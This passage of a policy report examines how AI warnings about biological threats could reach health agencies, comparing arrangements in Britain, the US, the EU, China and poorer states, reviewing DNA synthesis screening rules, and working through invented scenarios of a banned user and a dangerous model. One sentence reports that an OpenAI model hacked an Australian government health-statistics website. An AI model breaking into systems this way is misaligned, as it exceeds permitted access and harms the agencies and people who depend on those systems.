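Giving the contribution as credits deepens the dependence, because credits can only buy the donor's own product. Researchers will build their software around it and may find it expensive to change supplier later. The credits also probably cost the company less than their face value, which makes the £200 million look more generous than it is. Anthropic also has a personal connection to the government through Matt Clifford, who praised the lab on the company's behalf and, as Reid noted, had earlier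 been the prime minister's AI adviser. This isn't evidence of wrongdoing, but it means the public will want to see the terms.

A lab that uses frontier AI has to get it from the few companies that make it, and public money alone would not guarantee access to restricted models. Two large donors are also better than one because researchers could compare their models and move some work between them. The companies were already making such arrangements elsewhere. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reported that DeepMind alone claimed more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups.

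How serious the lab's conflict of interest is depends mostly on its task. Developing a vaccine with donated credits creates only a modest conflict, because a trial will show whether the vaccine works, but judging whether a donor's model is safe would create a serious one. Britain has so far kept that work in the AI Security Institute, which received another £120 million of public money in the same announcement. The objection would be much stronger if ministers asked the lab for advice on the risks of its donors' models, or if the institute came to rely on the lab's findings.

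The government could answer much of the criticism by publishing its agreements with the companies. Readers would want to know whether a donor may withdraw access after an unwelcome result or delay a paper, and whether staff may report a dangerous finding directly to UKHSA and the institute.

### The United States

In the United States, the Commerce Department, the health department and the White House are mainly responsible for this work. Commerce houses the AI institute, CAISSI. The health department includes the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The White House sets policy through its science office and national security staff, and the Super Intelligence Force now also has authority.

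The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a short section on biosecurity with three measures. Two concern the makers and buyers of synthetic DNA. Under the third, the institute is to build and maintain tests of national security risks with security agencies and research institutions. This measure does not name the health department. The research institutions could include medical ones, but the CDC has no guaranteed part in designing the tests or reading the results.

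An earlier taskforce on AI and national security, which the institute set up in November 2024, included the NIH alongside the departments of defence, energy and homeland security. It is unclear whether the group still has a role. The NIH also seems an odd choice as the only health member, because it funds research and does not run outbreak investigations.

The CDC has information that would make AI warnings more useful. The CDC and the Agriculture Department register laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. With enough detail about a suspicious user, the CDC could often find out whether that person worked in one of them.

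Health agencies have more influence over laboratory research. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, until a new policy was ready. He gave officials 120 days to replace the existing 2024 policy, but a new policy on dangerous research did not follow until July 2026. The NIH has influence because it pays for much of the country's medical research and can withhold money from institutions that break the rules.

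Funding conditions are a weak way to reach AI developers, because most don't depend on federal research grants. The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to consider the risks of computer models in biology but didn't require it. The government could reasonably set stricter conditions for a university that trains a biological AI model with federal money, but those conditions wouldn't cover a company that trains a similar model with its own money.

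Press reports have also described a White House order on AI-enabled biological threats. A presidential order could connect the institute and the CDC faster than Congress could, because the president can direct both of their departments, but it might not last. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the previous administration's main AI order, which had assigned several departments work on biological risks.

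Coordination also needs dedicated staff. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, but the office had lost almost all its staff by mid-2025, according to press reports. Researchers at the Belfer Center want the United States to use AI, wastewater monitoring and genetic sequencing to shorten the time between detecting a biological anomaly and responding to it. These tools would produce more signals for staff to assess, including some that only an AI tester could explain.

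### The European Union

The European Commission includes the AI Office, which is part of its digital department, and two health bodies. The health department writes health law, and HERA, the health emergency authority, prepares supplies of vaccines and treatments. When the present Commission took office in December 2024, each of the three reported to a different commissioner. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), a separate agency near Stockholm, monitors infectious diseases and assesses outbreaks but cannot give orders to national governments.

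Nothing appears to formally require the AI Office to tell HERA or ECDC about a dangerous biological finding, or to require them to consult the AI Office during an unusual outbreak. Officials can still talk informally. The AI Act lets its board of national representatives invite other European bodies when a subject concerns them, so ECDC could attend a discussion of biological risks if the board invited it.

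HERA has an interest in what the AI Office learns. In 2022, it named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as one of its three main priorities, alongside pathogens that could cause a pandemic and resistance to antibiotics. If the AI Office told HERA which kinds of pathogen a new model made easier to work with, HERA could check whether Europe had treatments for them.

The EU's health alert system is another possible route. A 2022 regulation on serious cross-border health threats requires national authorities to send an alert within 24 hours in certain cases. It covers biological threats of any cause and threats of unknown origin. The other governments and the Commission see the alert, and a committee of national health officials coordinates the response. A government could probably use the system for a dangerous virus made with AI. Using it for an AI model that nobody had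 yet misused would raise much the same difficulty as under the IHR, because the regulation concerns hazards that spread, or carry a significant risk of spreading, between countries.

The Commission could create the missing link between the AI Office and the health bodies HERA and ECDC without a new law. The three could agree on contact officers, a short form for reporting AI findings, and who decides whether to alert national ministries.

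### China

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, gives health officials a firm role in biosecurity. It sets up a national coordination mechanism under the Communist Party's top national security body, which brings together the health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs authorities and the military. The law also provides for a shared information platform that departments contribute to. On paper, the platform resembles the Biothreats Radar and has a stronger legal basis.

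The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, leads on many of the country's AI rules. A national AI safety framework published under its guidance in 2024, and revised in 2025, lists the spread of knowledge about biological weapons among the risks of AI. China's counterpart to foreign AI institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of research bodies. None of these arrangements gives health officials a clearly defined role in testing models.

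China could pass an AI warning to health officials quickly because the same party leadership oversees both the AI and health sides, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. A foreign health ministry would also struggle to know whom to approach, since Chinese health authorities may not be allowed to discuss a matter that security officials regard as theirs.

### States with no AI institute

Most countries have no public body that can test a frontier model, and many also have weak laboratory controls. The most detailed comparison is the Global Health Security Index, which NTI publishes with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In its 2021 edition, 195 countries averaged 38.9 out of 100 overall and 28.4 for preventing the emergence of pathogens, the category that includes biosecurity and biosafety. The index found that 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research.

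The figures are old, and they mostly measure whether a country has published laws and plans. The United States came first in the 2019 edition and then suffered one of the largest recorded COVID-19 death tolls, so a high score doesn't guarantee a good response. Even so, a very low score for laboratory oversight suggests that a government told about suspicious work might not know which laboratories to visit.

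African states can turn to the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency. It has worked on a model legal framework for biosafety and biosecurity and on training and certifying specialists. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI institutes, but most of its neighbours have no such institute. A regional agency could interpret AI findings for many countries, so that each would not need to build its own testing centre.

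Africa CDC puts other needs ahead of AI testing, as will a health minister with too few laboratories and an Ebola epidemic in a neighbouring country. Through its reform programme, the New Public Health Order, Africa CDC seeks strong public health institutions, a larger health workforce, local manufacturing of medical products, more domestic funding and fairer partnerships. Developing countries have made similar demands in the PABS talks, where they want a dependable return for their data.

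That need not prevent cooperation, since the same laboratory and trained staff would serve both purposes. British projects in Africa already support disease surveillance and diagnosis to defend against both natural and deliberate outbreaks. But the sums are small. Britain reported spending just over £5 million on reducing biological threats in 52 countries, an average of about £100,000 each. It plans to contribute about 20 times that total in public money to the AI Biosecurity Lab.

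Poorer states also depend on others for information. The epidemiologist who could not tell from Anthropic's published misuse cases that their own country was involved would have needed a private message from the company or from a government that knew about the case. Countries with no AI institute have no obvious office to receive such a message, and a ministry's general address is a poor substitute.

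### Are health bodies left out of AI forums?

Health bodies have little place in the AI governance forums that deal with dangerous AI capabilities. Governments join the international testing network through AI institutes or similar offices, and technology ministries and heads of government have dominated the AI summits.

Governments generally accept health officials as experts on whether an AI tool will help patients, but are less ready to show them what a model could help an attacker do. National medicines regulators already assess software that helps doctors diagnose patients, and Britain's will work with the new lab on medicines designed by AI. WHO published guidance on the ethics of AI for health in 2021 and on large general-purpose models in 2024.

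AI bodies are also missing from health forums. They do not appear in Britain's list of biosurveillance departments, and the EU's health security committee consists of national health officials. Some of this separation is deliberate, because a finding about weapons is safer if fewer people know it. Much of it probably exists because most of these committees are older than the AI institutes.

Health bodies also need to pass information to AI bodies. If a public health laboratory finds signs that a pathogen in a patient's sample was engineered, an AI institute could ask developers whether anyone had recently sought help with that pathogen. Health agencies can also be victims of AI incidents. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. A hacked agency would need to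 reach the right person at an AI company or institute quickly, at least to learn whether the model had changed any data.

### How the arrangements compare

| Place | Who leads | Does health have a seat in AI safety work? | Do warnings flow both ways? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office for both AI testing and biosecurity coordination; UKHSA for disease | Partly: UKHSA is a partner in the AI Biosecurity Initiative, with no published role in model testing | Possible through the Cabinet Office; no published procedure in either direction |
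| United States | Commerce Department for AI testing; health department for disease; White House for policy | Not guaranteed; the NIH joined a 2024 taskforce whose present role is unclear | No public evidence of a regular exchange |
| European Union | AI Office for models; health department, HERA and ECDC for health | By invitation | No formal duty in either direction |
| China | Internet regulator for many AI rules; a national mechanism under the party leadership for biosecurity | Firm seat on biosecurity, no clear one on AI | Possible through the party leadership; not visible from outside |
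| States with no AI institute | Usually the health ministry for disease; often nobody for AI testing | Seldom any national AI safety body to join | They depend on companies, allies or regional bodies |

These gaps could keep a warning from reaching either country's health agency, even when the two governments have good relations, capable testers and experienced epidemiologists. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model gives serious help with a dangerous virus, and tells its British counterpart. UKHSA will hear of it only if somebody in the Cabinet Office passes the finding on. The CDC could warn UKHSA directly, but it may not have heard of the finding either.

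## How is the screening of synthetic DNA coordinated across borders?

A company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA can check what a customer has ordered, and who the customer is, before making it. No treaty requires these checks, known as synthesis screening, and many countries have no rules on them. Coordination across borders depends mostly on a voluntary technical standard, an industry agreement and free software. In November 2026 the United States adopted a screening policy backed by government testing and penalties, but it binds only recipients of federal research money.

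A virus designed with an AI model is only a computer file until somebody makes the molecule. Automation is bringing design and production closer together. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The combined system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of the ingredients for a gram of a standard protein from $698 to $422. People still had to keep the laboratory running. Laboratories still order much of their DNA from companies, which can refuse to make it.

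AI officials care about screening because it may still stop someone who has already downloaded a dangerous model. Health officials want to know early if someone is seeking a dangerous pathogen, but in an epidemic they also need vaccine developers to get DNA quickly. Science ministries fund many of the customers. In the United States, the health department wrote early guidance, and the 2024 rules resulted from President Biden's executive order on AI, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American AI institute, will now also test screening software.

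### What a provider checks

Screening begins with software that compares an order with known "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software finds a match, the provider looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence. A specialist has to handle doubtful cases because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones and most people who order such sequences have good reasons.

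Providers also keep records and report orders that look illegitimate. The 2024 American framework required both, and required providers to protect their own computers, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. The health department's guidance, ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also recommends that a laboratory passing on DNA containing a sequence of concern verify the recipient and record the transfer.

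Benchtop synthesisers complicate screening because they make DNA inside the customer's laboratory. No outside company sees the order unless the machine sends it for checking, so the rules increasingly cover the machines too.

Research published in 2025 found that sequence matching was less effective against AI-designed variants in computer tests. Vendors updated their tools in response, and developers are now working on checks that predict what a sequence does.

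### Rules in the United States

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice as a series of reactions that began after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. The 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences, but suppliers attested to their own compliance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The replacement arrived 15 months after the deadline.

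*New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that from 13 October DNA providers would have to detect sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resembled nothing on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it by early October. About three weeks after the change was due, the White House replaced the framework.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the US policy issued on 5 November. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that NIST has verified. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least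 eight years. A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers by trying to get past their controls. A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* report, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

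The policy still leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it applies only to new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many older ones. NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide, and a later president could change the policy.

Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a health agency would probably hear of a suspicious order only if those authorities passed it on. It similarly depends on others for AI warnings.

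Congress could extend screening to all gene synthesis providers. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require them to screen orders and customers. It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills early in its next term, which starts in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In California, Assembly Bill 1864 sought similar requirements during the legislative session that ended in November 2026, but Gammack warned that different rules in each state would be hard to administer.

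### Rules elsewhere

Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024 for providers and users of synthetic DNA. The government has since surveyed how many follow it, and in July 2026 it promised to decide within a year whether to make the guidance law. In August, Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported that Britain planned to tighten controls on the use of AI in gene-making technology. No binding rule appears to have followed. The break-up of the technology department, which published the guidance, may slow the decision on whether to make it law.

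The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. Its biosecurity provisions would require companies that sell benchtop DNA synthesizers, or synthetic DNA containing sequences of concern, to check customers and report suspicious orders. As an EU regulation, it would apply directly in every member state, but national authorities would enforce it. The European Parliament and the member governments have to agree on the text before it can become law.

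New Zealand has approached screening through a wider reform of its gene technology law. A bill introduced in December 2024 would create a new regulator, and regulations could later set detailed screening duties. Parliament does not appear to have passed the bill.

| Rules | Who is covered | Binding force | Who enforces them | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | Buyers with federal life sciences funding and, through them, their suppliers | Condition of funding | Funding agencies; NIST tests screeners and suppliers | Issued in November 2026; full force in October 2027 |
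| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Gene synthesis providers, whoever the customer is | Would be law | Commerce Department under S. 3741 | Not passed; lapse in January 2027 |
| UK guidance | Providers and users | Voluntary | Nobody | In use; decision on making it law pending |
| EU Biotech Act | Sellers of sequences of concern and benchtop machines | Would be law in all member states | National authorities | Proposal |
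| New Zealand bill | Probably for later regulations to define | Would allow binding rules | Planned gene technology regulator | Apparently not passed |

The British and EU officials writing these rules have held a technical exchange on engineering biology that included synthesis screening. If the two sides adopted different lists of sequences or different customer checks, a company selling to both would have to run two systems.

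### Standards that cross borders

The industry acted before most governments. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Members operate in several countries, so the protocol applies across borders more easily than a national law. But Gammack, whose company follows such rules, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". The consortium cannot force companies to join, and it cannot fine members that fail to follow the protocol.

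ISO 20688-2, an international standard published in 2024, covers the production and quality of synthetic genes and includes biosecurity screening. It is voluntary, but customers can require it in contracts, and governments can refer to it in laws instead of writing their own technical rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends that the United States align its requirements with ISO standards. This would help foreign suppliers that already meet them. However, ISO revises its standards slowly, and screening software may need an update within weeks.

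The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva that grew out of work at NTI, tries to make screening affordable. It distributes free, open-source software called the Common Mechanism, which identifies sequences of concern and the regulated pathogens they most closely match. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* introduced the software to address several barriers, including the cost of building tools and the difficulty of fitting them to different countries and business practices. A small company in a country with no screening rules could use the software without paying for a licence, but the company would still need someone who could judge the results.

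Governments have also worked through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Britain helped develop the OECD's Recommendation on Responsible Innovation in Synthetic Biology and co-hosted a workshop on its provisions for biosafety, biosecurity and public participation. OECD recommendations aren't legally binding, though members are expected to follow them. China, home to some of the largest DNA manufacturers, is not a member, and neither is India.

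WHO has a smaller part. It can advise health ministries on laboratory biosecurity, but it does not license or inspect DNA providers. Smallpox is a special case because the disease no longer occurs naturally and only two laboratories are authorised to keep the virus, so WHO's recommendations restrict who may make, hold or pass on the virus's DNA. That system is manageable for one eradicated disease and a handful of laboratories, but WHO would need far more staff to supervise orders for every dangerous pathogen.

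American purchasing power may spread screening faster than any of these bodies. Hopkins argues that foreign companies could adopt screening to keep selling in the US, without any diplomatic agreement. A manufacturer in Asia that sells to American universities would presumably have to become a certified supplier. Gronvall's objection that the policy stops at the American border still applies to companies that sell only at home or to other countries without rules. Those companies have the least to gain from certification and may be the ones whose customers nobody else checks.

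Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds DNA security, and Alexanian helped build the Common Mechanism. They also want policies and disclosures to leave an attacker unsure which companies would let an order through. That uncertainty could be hard to combine with certification, because honest buyers need to know which suppliers have passed.

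### A customer refused in one country

Suppose a British provider receives an order from someone who says he has founded a small vaccine company. The provider's software flags a sequence of concern, and a specialist asks where the laboratory is, who is responsible for its safety and what the project is for. The answers are vague, so the provider refuses the order. The customer then places the same order with a company in a country that has no screening rules.

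The second company may screen the order anyway, especially if it belongs to the consortium or sells to American universities. Without screening, it will probably make the DNA and post it. Even if it screens the order, its staff will see only a new customer and cannot know that a specialist in Britain found his explanation unconvincing.

The two governments may not close this gap either. The British provider could tell the police, who might contact their counterparts abroad if they knew where the customer had gone, but they probably wouldn't know. Britain and Canada have paid for an INTERPOL project that trains police in biosecurity, so officers in the second country might know what to do with such a message if they received one. Export controls could stop the parcel only if the second country controlled that sequence and somebody recognised it.

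The new policy would regulate the buyer by forbidding anyone with US federal funding to use an uncertified supplier, even one abroad. Buyers who broke this rule would risk losing their grants, but privately funded buyers would risk nothing under the policy.

He may also be telling the truth. A real founder might not have a safety officer yet, or might write poorly in English. The British provider would be right to refuse until it had better evidence, but a worldwide ban based on one unsatisfactory exchange would be unfair and could stop useful work.

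### Sharing refusals

Companies would first have to agree on what counts as a refusal. A customer who gave a false identity should be in a different category from one who forgot to send a form. Companies would also need a reliable way to recognise the same customer under slightly different names, a contact at each company, an expiry date for entries and a way for customers to correct mistakes. The record would have to leave out most details of each order, because a list of dangerous sequences that people had tried to buy would be worth stealing.

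Two existing systems for reporting refused or suspicious sales could work for synthetic DNA. Members of the Australia Group tell one another when they refuse an export licence, and are expected to consult the refusing government before approving essentially the same sale. In the EU, sellers of certain chemicals that can be made into explosives must report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours. Both systems rely on governments to receive the reports, so a country without screening rules would need to appoint someone to receive them.

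European privacy law would probably allow a limited exchange of customer data. A company can have a legitimate interest in preventing crime, but it must share no more personal data than necessary, keep the data accurate and respect the customer's right to object. Sending the data outside Europe requires further safeguards. The law is stricter about information on criminal offences, so a note that a provider could not confirm a customer's identity would be easier to justify than one calling the customer a suspected terrorist.

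Competition law also poses a problem, because a court may treat an agreement between rival companies not to serve a named customer as an illegal boycott, whatever their motives. The legal risk would be lower if an independent body shared the facts and each company then made its own decision. The exchange should also exclude prices and sales volumes, which competitors could use against one another. Lawmakers could remove much of the remaining doubt by explicitly protecting these exchanges, as American law does for banks that share suspicions about money laundering under set conditions.

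Under pressure to avoid suspicious clients, some banks have closed the accounts of whole groups of customers instead of examining them one by one. A DNA company could similarly refuse orders from all researchers in countries it considered risky, and a laboratory in a poor country might then be unable to get material for an outbreak test.

Alternatively, the authorities could connect the reports, so that companies would have to share less with competitors. Under the new American policy, verified screeners will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities, which could notice one customer approaching several companies. Monrad and colleagues also want better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police. But NTI's account of the American policy describes no procedure for telling foreign governments, so the customer in the example could still go unnoticed once he left the country.

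### Cost and delay

Providers complain mainly that screening costs money and that careless competitors can avoid the cost. Gronvall told KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes kept falling while screening costs stayed fairly constant. Software can handle most of the work, but a near match takes up a highly paid employee's time. Gammack adds that screening delays some orders and sometimes means turning business away, and that a provider that skips the checks may win the order.

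Both call for the government to make this competition fairer. Gronvall argued for requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that follow the guidelines, so that screening would give suppliers an advantage. Seven years later, the American policy imposes this requirement and adds verification. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), whose signatories include life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials, went further in June and called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping.

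Established companies have a commercial interest in this outcome because they already have screening staff and a new competitor might not. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks. Free software reduces the burden on small companies, and a government could pay for an expert service to review their doubtful orders.

Researchers worry more about delay and paperwork. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomed the American policy, expects it to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers, 王 reports. The penalties may add to that work, because a university that could lose its funding over one researcher's purchase will probably check every purchase itself. Supporters reply that software should clear routine orders quickly. Monrad and colleagues make cheap, easy access for legitimate customers one of their measures of success, but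 they give no figures for current delays. Providers could approve public health laboratories in advance, so that identity checks would not delay urgent orders during an outbreak.

An older objection to regulation is that it can't keep up with the technology. *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that binding rules are slow to write and hard to change, and favoured voluntary guidelines backed by government policy. The United States took 18 months to replace its framework, which supports the first part of this argument. Lawmakers can partly address the problem by putting the duty to screen in law and leaving the technical details to a standards body. NTI proposes reviewing the rules every two years, and NIST could update its list of sequences more often.

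Those updates need funding. Hindustan Times argues that screening needs constant maintenance, including checks that updates work and that suppliers have installed them. It suggests that India could provide this maintenance as an affordable service for laboratories at home and in other developing countries. India's drug companies already have experience satisfying foreign inspectors. But an Indian certificate would help a supplier abroad only if other governments accepted it. Neither the American policy, as NTI describes it, nor the British guidance appears to provide for recognising another country's screening tests.

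## How could an AI warning reach health ministries, and who should run the channel?

When a DNA company refuses a suspicious order or an AI developer bans a suspicious user, it may have seen something that matters to doctors, but it has no obvious person in the health system to call. No rule clearly requires anyone to pass an AI warning to a health ministry before anyone falls ill, and no international office is responsible for receiving one. Governments could fix much of this cheaply by naming contacts and agreeing on how to respond to each kind of warning. Choosing an organization to run the channel is harder, because governments are least willing to send secrets to the bodies with the most member countries.

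### A banned user and a hospital ten days later

In this invented case, an AI developer in California bans a user at 9 a.m. on a Monday because the user's requests over three weeks have come to look like an attempt to make a dangerous respiratory virus. The payment details point to a city in a country with no AI institute. They may be false, since users in several misuse cases that Anthropic published had hidden their locations. On Thursday of the following week, a hospital in that city reports six patients with severe pneumonia and no common cause.

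| Time since the ban | What happens | Whom the rules require someone to tell | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The developer closes the account | Nobody, because nobody is hurt | The developer |
| Hours 1 to 24 | The developer chooses to alert other AI companies and a US security agency | Nobody | AI companies and the agency |
| Days 2 to 10 | The agency tries to identify the user and may ask foreign police for help | Nobody | Security officials, perhaps in two countries |
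| Day 6 | The hospital admits the first patient | Nobody yet, since one case of pneumonia is not unusual | The patient's doctors |
| Day 10 (hour 240) | Doctors notice six similar cases | Local and then national health officials, at once | Health officials, who have not heard of the ban |
| Day 12 (hour 288) | National officials reach their deadline for assessing the report | WHO, within the next 24 hours | The same health officials |
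| Day 13 (hour 312) | The state reaches its deadline for notifying WHO | WHO | WHO, which has not heard of the ban either |
| Later | The developer reads about the outbreak in the news | Perhaps AI regulators, if it suspects that its model contributed to serious harm | AI regulators, but not the hospital |

The developer's message reaches only the security agency. American officials have half of the evidence and foreign health officials have the other half, but neither group has a reason to look for the rest. WHO could ask Washington for help, but the United States has left the organisation.

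The alert to other companies would not reach the hospital either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which the six companies in its sharing agreement may use what they receive. All nine concern the safety and security of AI, such as improving a model's safeguards. Warning health agencies is not one of them, so a company that recognised the same user would probably need the sender's consent before alerting a health agency. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

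Hersman (2026) writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that American companies and the government have no established way to exchange information on biological risks. Hersman used to direct the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency and is now at the research organisation GovAI.

In one of Anthropic's real cases, the operator regained access within days of being banned in May 2026, and a public report of the case followed in September. A ban may therefore barely delay a determined user, which is a good reason to tell someone else promptly.

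### What the health agency could have done

Suppose the country's public health agency had received a short message on the Tuesday after the ban. The message would have said that someone, possibly in this city, seemed to be trying to make a virus from a certain family, and that the sender had no evidence of any physical material.

The agency could have checked whether its national laboratory had a test for that family. It could have asked the city's hospitals to send in samples from patients with severe pneumonia of unknown cause, and the laboratory regulator could have looked up who was licensed to hold related viruses. The agency could have focused the wastewater monitoring that the Belfer Center recommends, along with air sampling, on one city instead of a whole country. None of these steps would have required telling doctors about an AI model.

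The first patient's sample would then have gone to the national laboratory on day 6 instead of after day 10. If infections were doubling every four days, officials would have started work with about half as many people infected. The gain would be larger for a virus that spreads faster and would disappear if the laboratory had no suitable test.

A ten-day warning would do much less for vaccines. G7 governments have endorsed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Coller argues in *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats* that this goal assumes a natural outbreak, in which scientists may get some notice from infections in animals. With a designed pathogen, the first evidence may be sick people. Even with ten extra days, a country would still depend on isolation, protective equipment and existing drugs for the first months.

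The message might also have been wrong. The user could have been in another country, or had no laboratory and no real chance of making anything. The agency would then have used some staff time and run a few laboratory tests.

### A dangerous model and no suspect

In another invented case, a government AI institute tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives serious help with one family of viruses. Nobody has misused it. Within a day, the testers tell the developer and their own government, and perhaps AI institutes in friendly countries. Three weeks later, the developer releases the model with stronger safeguards, sends the EU AI Office a report and publishes the summary that California requires. A health official can now read that the model's biological risk is higher than its predecessor's, but probably can't learn which viruses are involved.

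The rules did not require anyone to inform a health ministry during those three weeks, and the finding is probably not an event under the IHR. The message reached AI and security officials in several governments, but they did not pass it on.

Hospitals had nothing to look for, but a ministry could have used the three weeks to check its tests and drug stocks for that family of viruses and find out which laboratories held those viruses. It could also have told the developer whether a vaccine or treatment existed. A company deciding on a release would presumably be more cautious if the virus had no treatment, but no company is required to ask a health agency first.

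Governments and companies still improvise when a model worries them. Hersman recounts that the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models on 12 June 2026 over concerns about their hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed the grounds, and the models returned on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman calls this a "pickup game" because they made up the rules as they went along. Improvising would be harder with a biological finding, since the relevant intelligence is more secret and fewer officials understand it.

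### Agreeing on triggers

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is regular and runs in both directions, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event. A finding about a model's ability suits a regular briefing, while a suspected user calls for something closer to an urgent report. The Forum warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to new reporting duties. It represents those companies, but the warning is still sensible.

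A trigger is an observable fact that officials have agreed will set off a particular action. A workable set for health agencies could be quite short:

| Finding | When to tell the health contact | What the health agency does |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives serious help with a type of pathogen; no suspect | At a regular briefing, before release if possible | Checks tests, stocks and laboratory controls |
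| A user appears to have a plan and a likely location; no sign of a pathogen | Within 24 hours | Prepares its laboratory and asks selected hospitals for samples |
| Someone has made or obtained a pathogen, or patients match an earlier warning | Immediately | Begins an outbreak response and an IHR assessment |

Panjabi proposed three triggers in October 2026, each with its own action:

- *Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert.* Independent evaluators should test models before release.
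- *Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs it through an automated laboratory.* Biological design tools should carry watermarks, hidden marks that let investigators trace a design to the tool that made it.
- *AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.* Governments should expand screening at DNA companies, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines.

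These triggers would limit the number of alarms, because Panjabi deliberately excludes cases where a model merely answers a dangerous question. They also focus on the step from a computer to a laboratory, where the remaining barriers are. But the actions tied to them are policies that governments would need months or years to put in place, whereas Panjabi's own rule for H5N1 in 2023 gave someone a task on the day its trigger occurred. The banned user in the invented case would probably not meet any of the three triggers until a DNA order was placed. A channel for health ministries needs an earlier trigger with a smaller response.

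False alarms are the main objection to acting so early. Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts in its 30-day review, and most were ordinary civilian science. A company that reported every such effort would send more than 400 warnings a year. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that vague definitions produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. In 1976 US officials vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that did not spread beyond one army base, and some of those vaccinated developed a rare nerve disorder. Preparing a laboratory would do far less harm. If one user warning in 200 concerned a real virus, and each warning took two working days to check, an agency would spend 400 working days on one early detection. A large agency might well accept that, but a ministry with a dozen epidemiologists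 could not spare the time, so somebody else would have to sort the warnings first.

### Named contacts

The Forum notes that information often fails to reach those who need it because nobody has the job of receiving it. To address this, INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) proposes that each government name one authoritative technical contact to connect its security, disease control and AI security bodies. ("AIxBio" means the combination of AI and biology.) Each government would also name a contact for other governments, which could be the same office. INHR, which has offices in Geneva and the United States, works with the Center for a New American Security, a research centre in Washington, to run a dialogue between American, Chinese and other experts.

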